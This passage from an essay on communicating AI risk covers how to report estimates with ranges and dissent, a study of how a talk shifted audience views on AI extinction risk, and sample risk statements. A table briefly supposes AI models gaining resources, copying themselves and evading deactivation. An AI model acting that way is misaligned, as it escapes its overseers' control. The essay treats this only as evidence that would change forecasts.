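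That is good evidence for printing ranges, but weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because official statistics have fairly narrow ranges and few people doubt that unemployment can be measured. Reporting dissent may also reduce trust more than reporting a range does. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that audiences tended to react badly to disagreement among experts, while numerical error ranges had neutral or positive effects. A writer who reports two camps should therefore explain why they differ, so that readers don't conclude that nobody knows anything.

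A presentation that gives no range can change people's estimates quickly. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

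The change was smaller than this suggests, because people chose from seven bands and the middle bands were 20 points wide, so the median could only stay the same or move by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of those who answered, 61% did not change their answer, while 29 people moved up and six moved down. Answers changed most among people who knew least about the subject.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
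|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' fall came from only two people. Some attendees may also have felt they ought to report more concern after the talk. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and it had no comparison group that heard a different speaker.

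Confidence rose too, most among people with little prior knowledge, who gained 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might equally show that an hour with one clear argument makes a hard question feel easier. The study reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares the hypothesis that people tended to move up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move up or down. The ratio is evidence about whether the event changed people's minds, not about whether AI is dangerous.

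The sceptics in the 2023 project hardly changed their views in eight weeks. If newcomers are the ones who change their minds, the first account they read matters most, and it should include the dissent.

### Rewriting "the risk is low"

Ruth could tell the electricity company that the risk of a blackout is low. She could also write this:

> We estimate a 1% chance that the AI system will cause a major blackout, in which at least 100,000 homes lose power for a day, in its first ten years of running the grid. Our range is 0.5% to 10%. The estimate assumes that the company keeps engineers who can take back manual control, and that safety rules stay as they are. It depends most on our assumption that the engineers would succeed nine times in ten. Our knowledge is weak because the system has had only one trial, in a mild winter. We have left out hacking, which might add two percentage points.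 Colin puts the chance at 10% because he expects the engineers to lose their skills. A drill would test this. If the engineers failed half the time, we would raise our estimate to 5%.

The statement gives the question, the conditions, an estimate with a range, the strength of knowledge, the main assumption, the dissent, and a result that would change the estimate. A company director can disagree with any sentence in it. Without the line about hacking, a reader would assume the figure covers every cause.

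The same parts can summarise a dispute in which nobody has a joint estimate. This table does so for the 2023 study.

| Part | Existential catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100? |
| Conditions | None. Participants allowed for whatever governments and developers might do. |
| Estimates and ranges | Sceptics: median 0.12%, from 0.0001% to 2%. Concerned: median 20%, from 2.4% to 55%. |
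| Strength of knowledge | Weak. There are no past cases and no accepted model, and experts disagree. |
| Main assumptions | Sceptics: the world changes slowly, and killing nearly everyone is hard. Concerned: alignment is hard, and developers have reasons to be careless. |
| Dissent | The organisers chose eleven people for each group, so the numbers don't show how common either view is. |
| What would change the estimates | If METR found that models can gain resources, copy themselves and evade deactivation, the median sceptic would go to about 1%. If experts accepted a solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would go to 2%. |

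One objection is that busy people will not read all this. A minister may get thirty such warnings in a week, and if each has seven parts, she may skip them all or focus on the wrong part. She might also use the dissent as an excuse to do nothing. The Lewis group made a similar complaint about the 1975 reactor study.

Ruth's statement takes less than a minute to read. A minister who has time for only the first sentence still gets a number, an event and a period, which is more than "low" would give her. The other sentences are for her advisers, or for when someone challenges the decision. An analyst who wants something shorter could add only the answers to Lohn's two extra questions. Short phrases also take up time later, when someone has to ask what they mean. In 1951 the planner learned what "serious possibility" meant only because he happened to ask Kent.

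Small and familiar risks do not need the full form, and a label from a published scale is enough. In an emergency, the analyst should give the estimate and the advice first. Dissent can go in a note if it would not change the decision, but an analyst who leaves out dissent that would change it makes the decision for the minister without telling her. It is still unclear whether officials decide better with statements like these. Wilson and colleagues, who propose a standard "AI Risk Report Card" with similar contents, want researchers to test it on the people who would use it.
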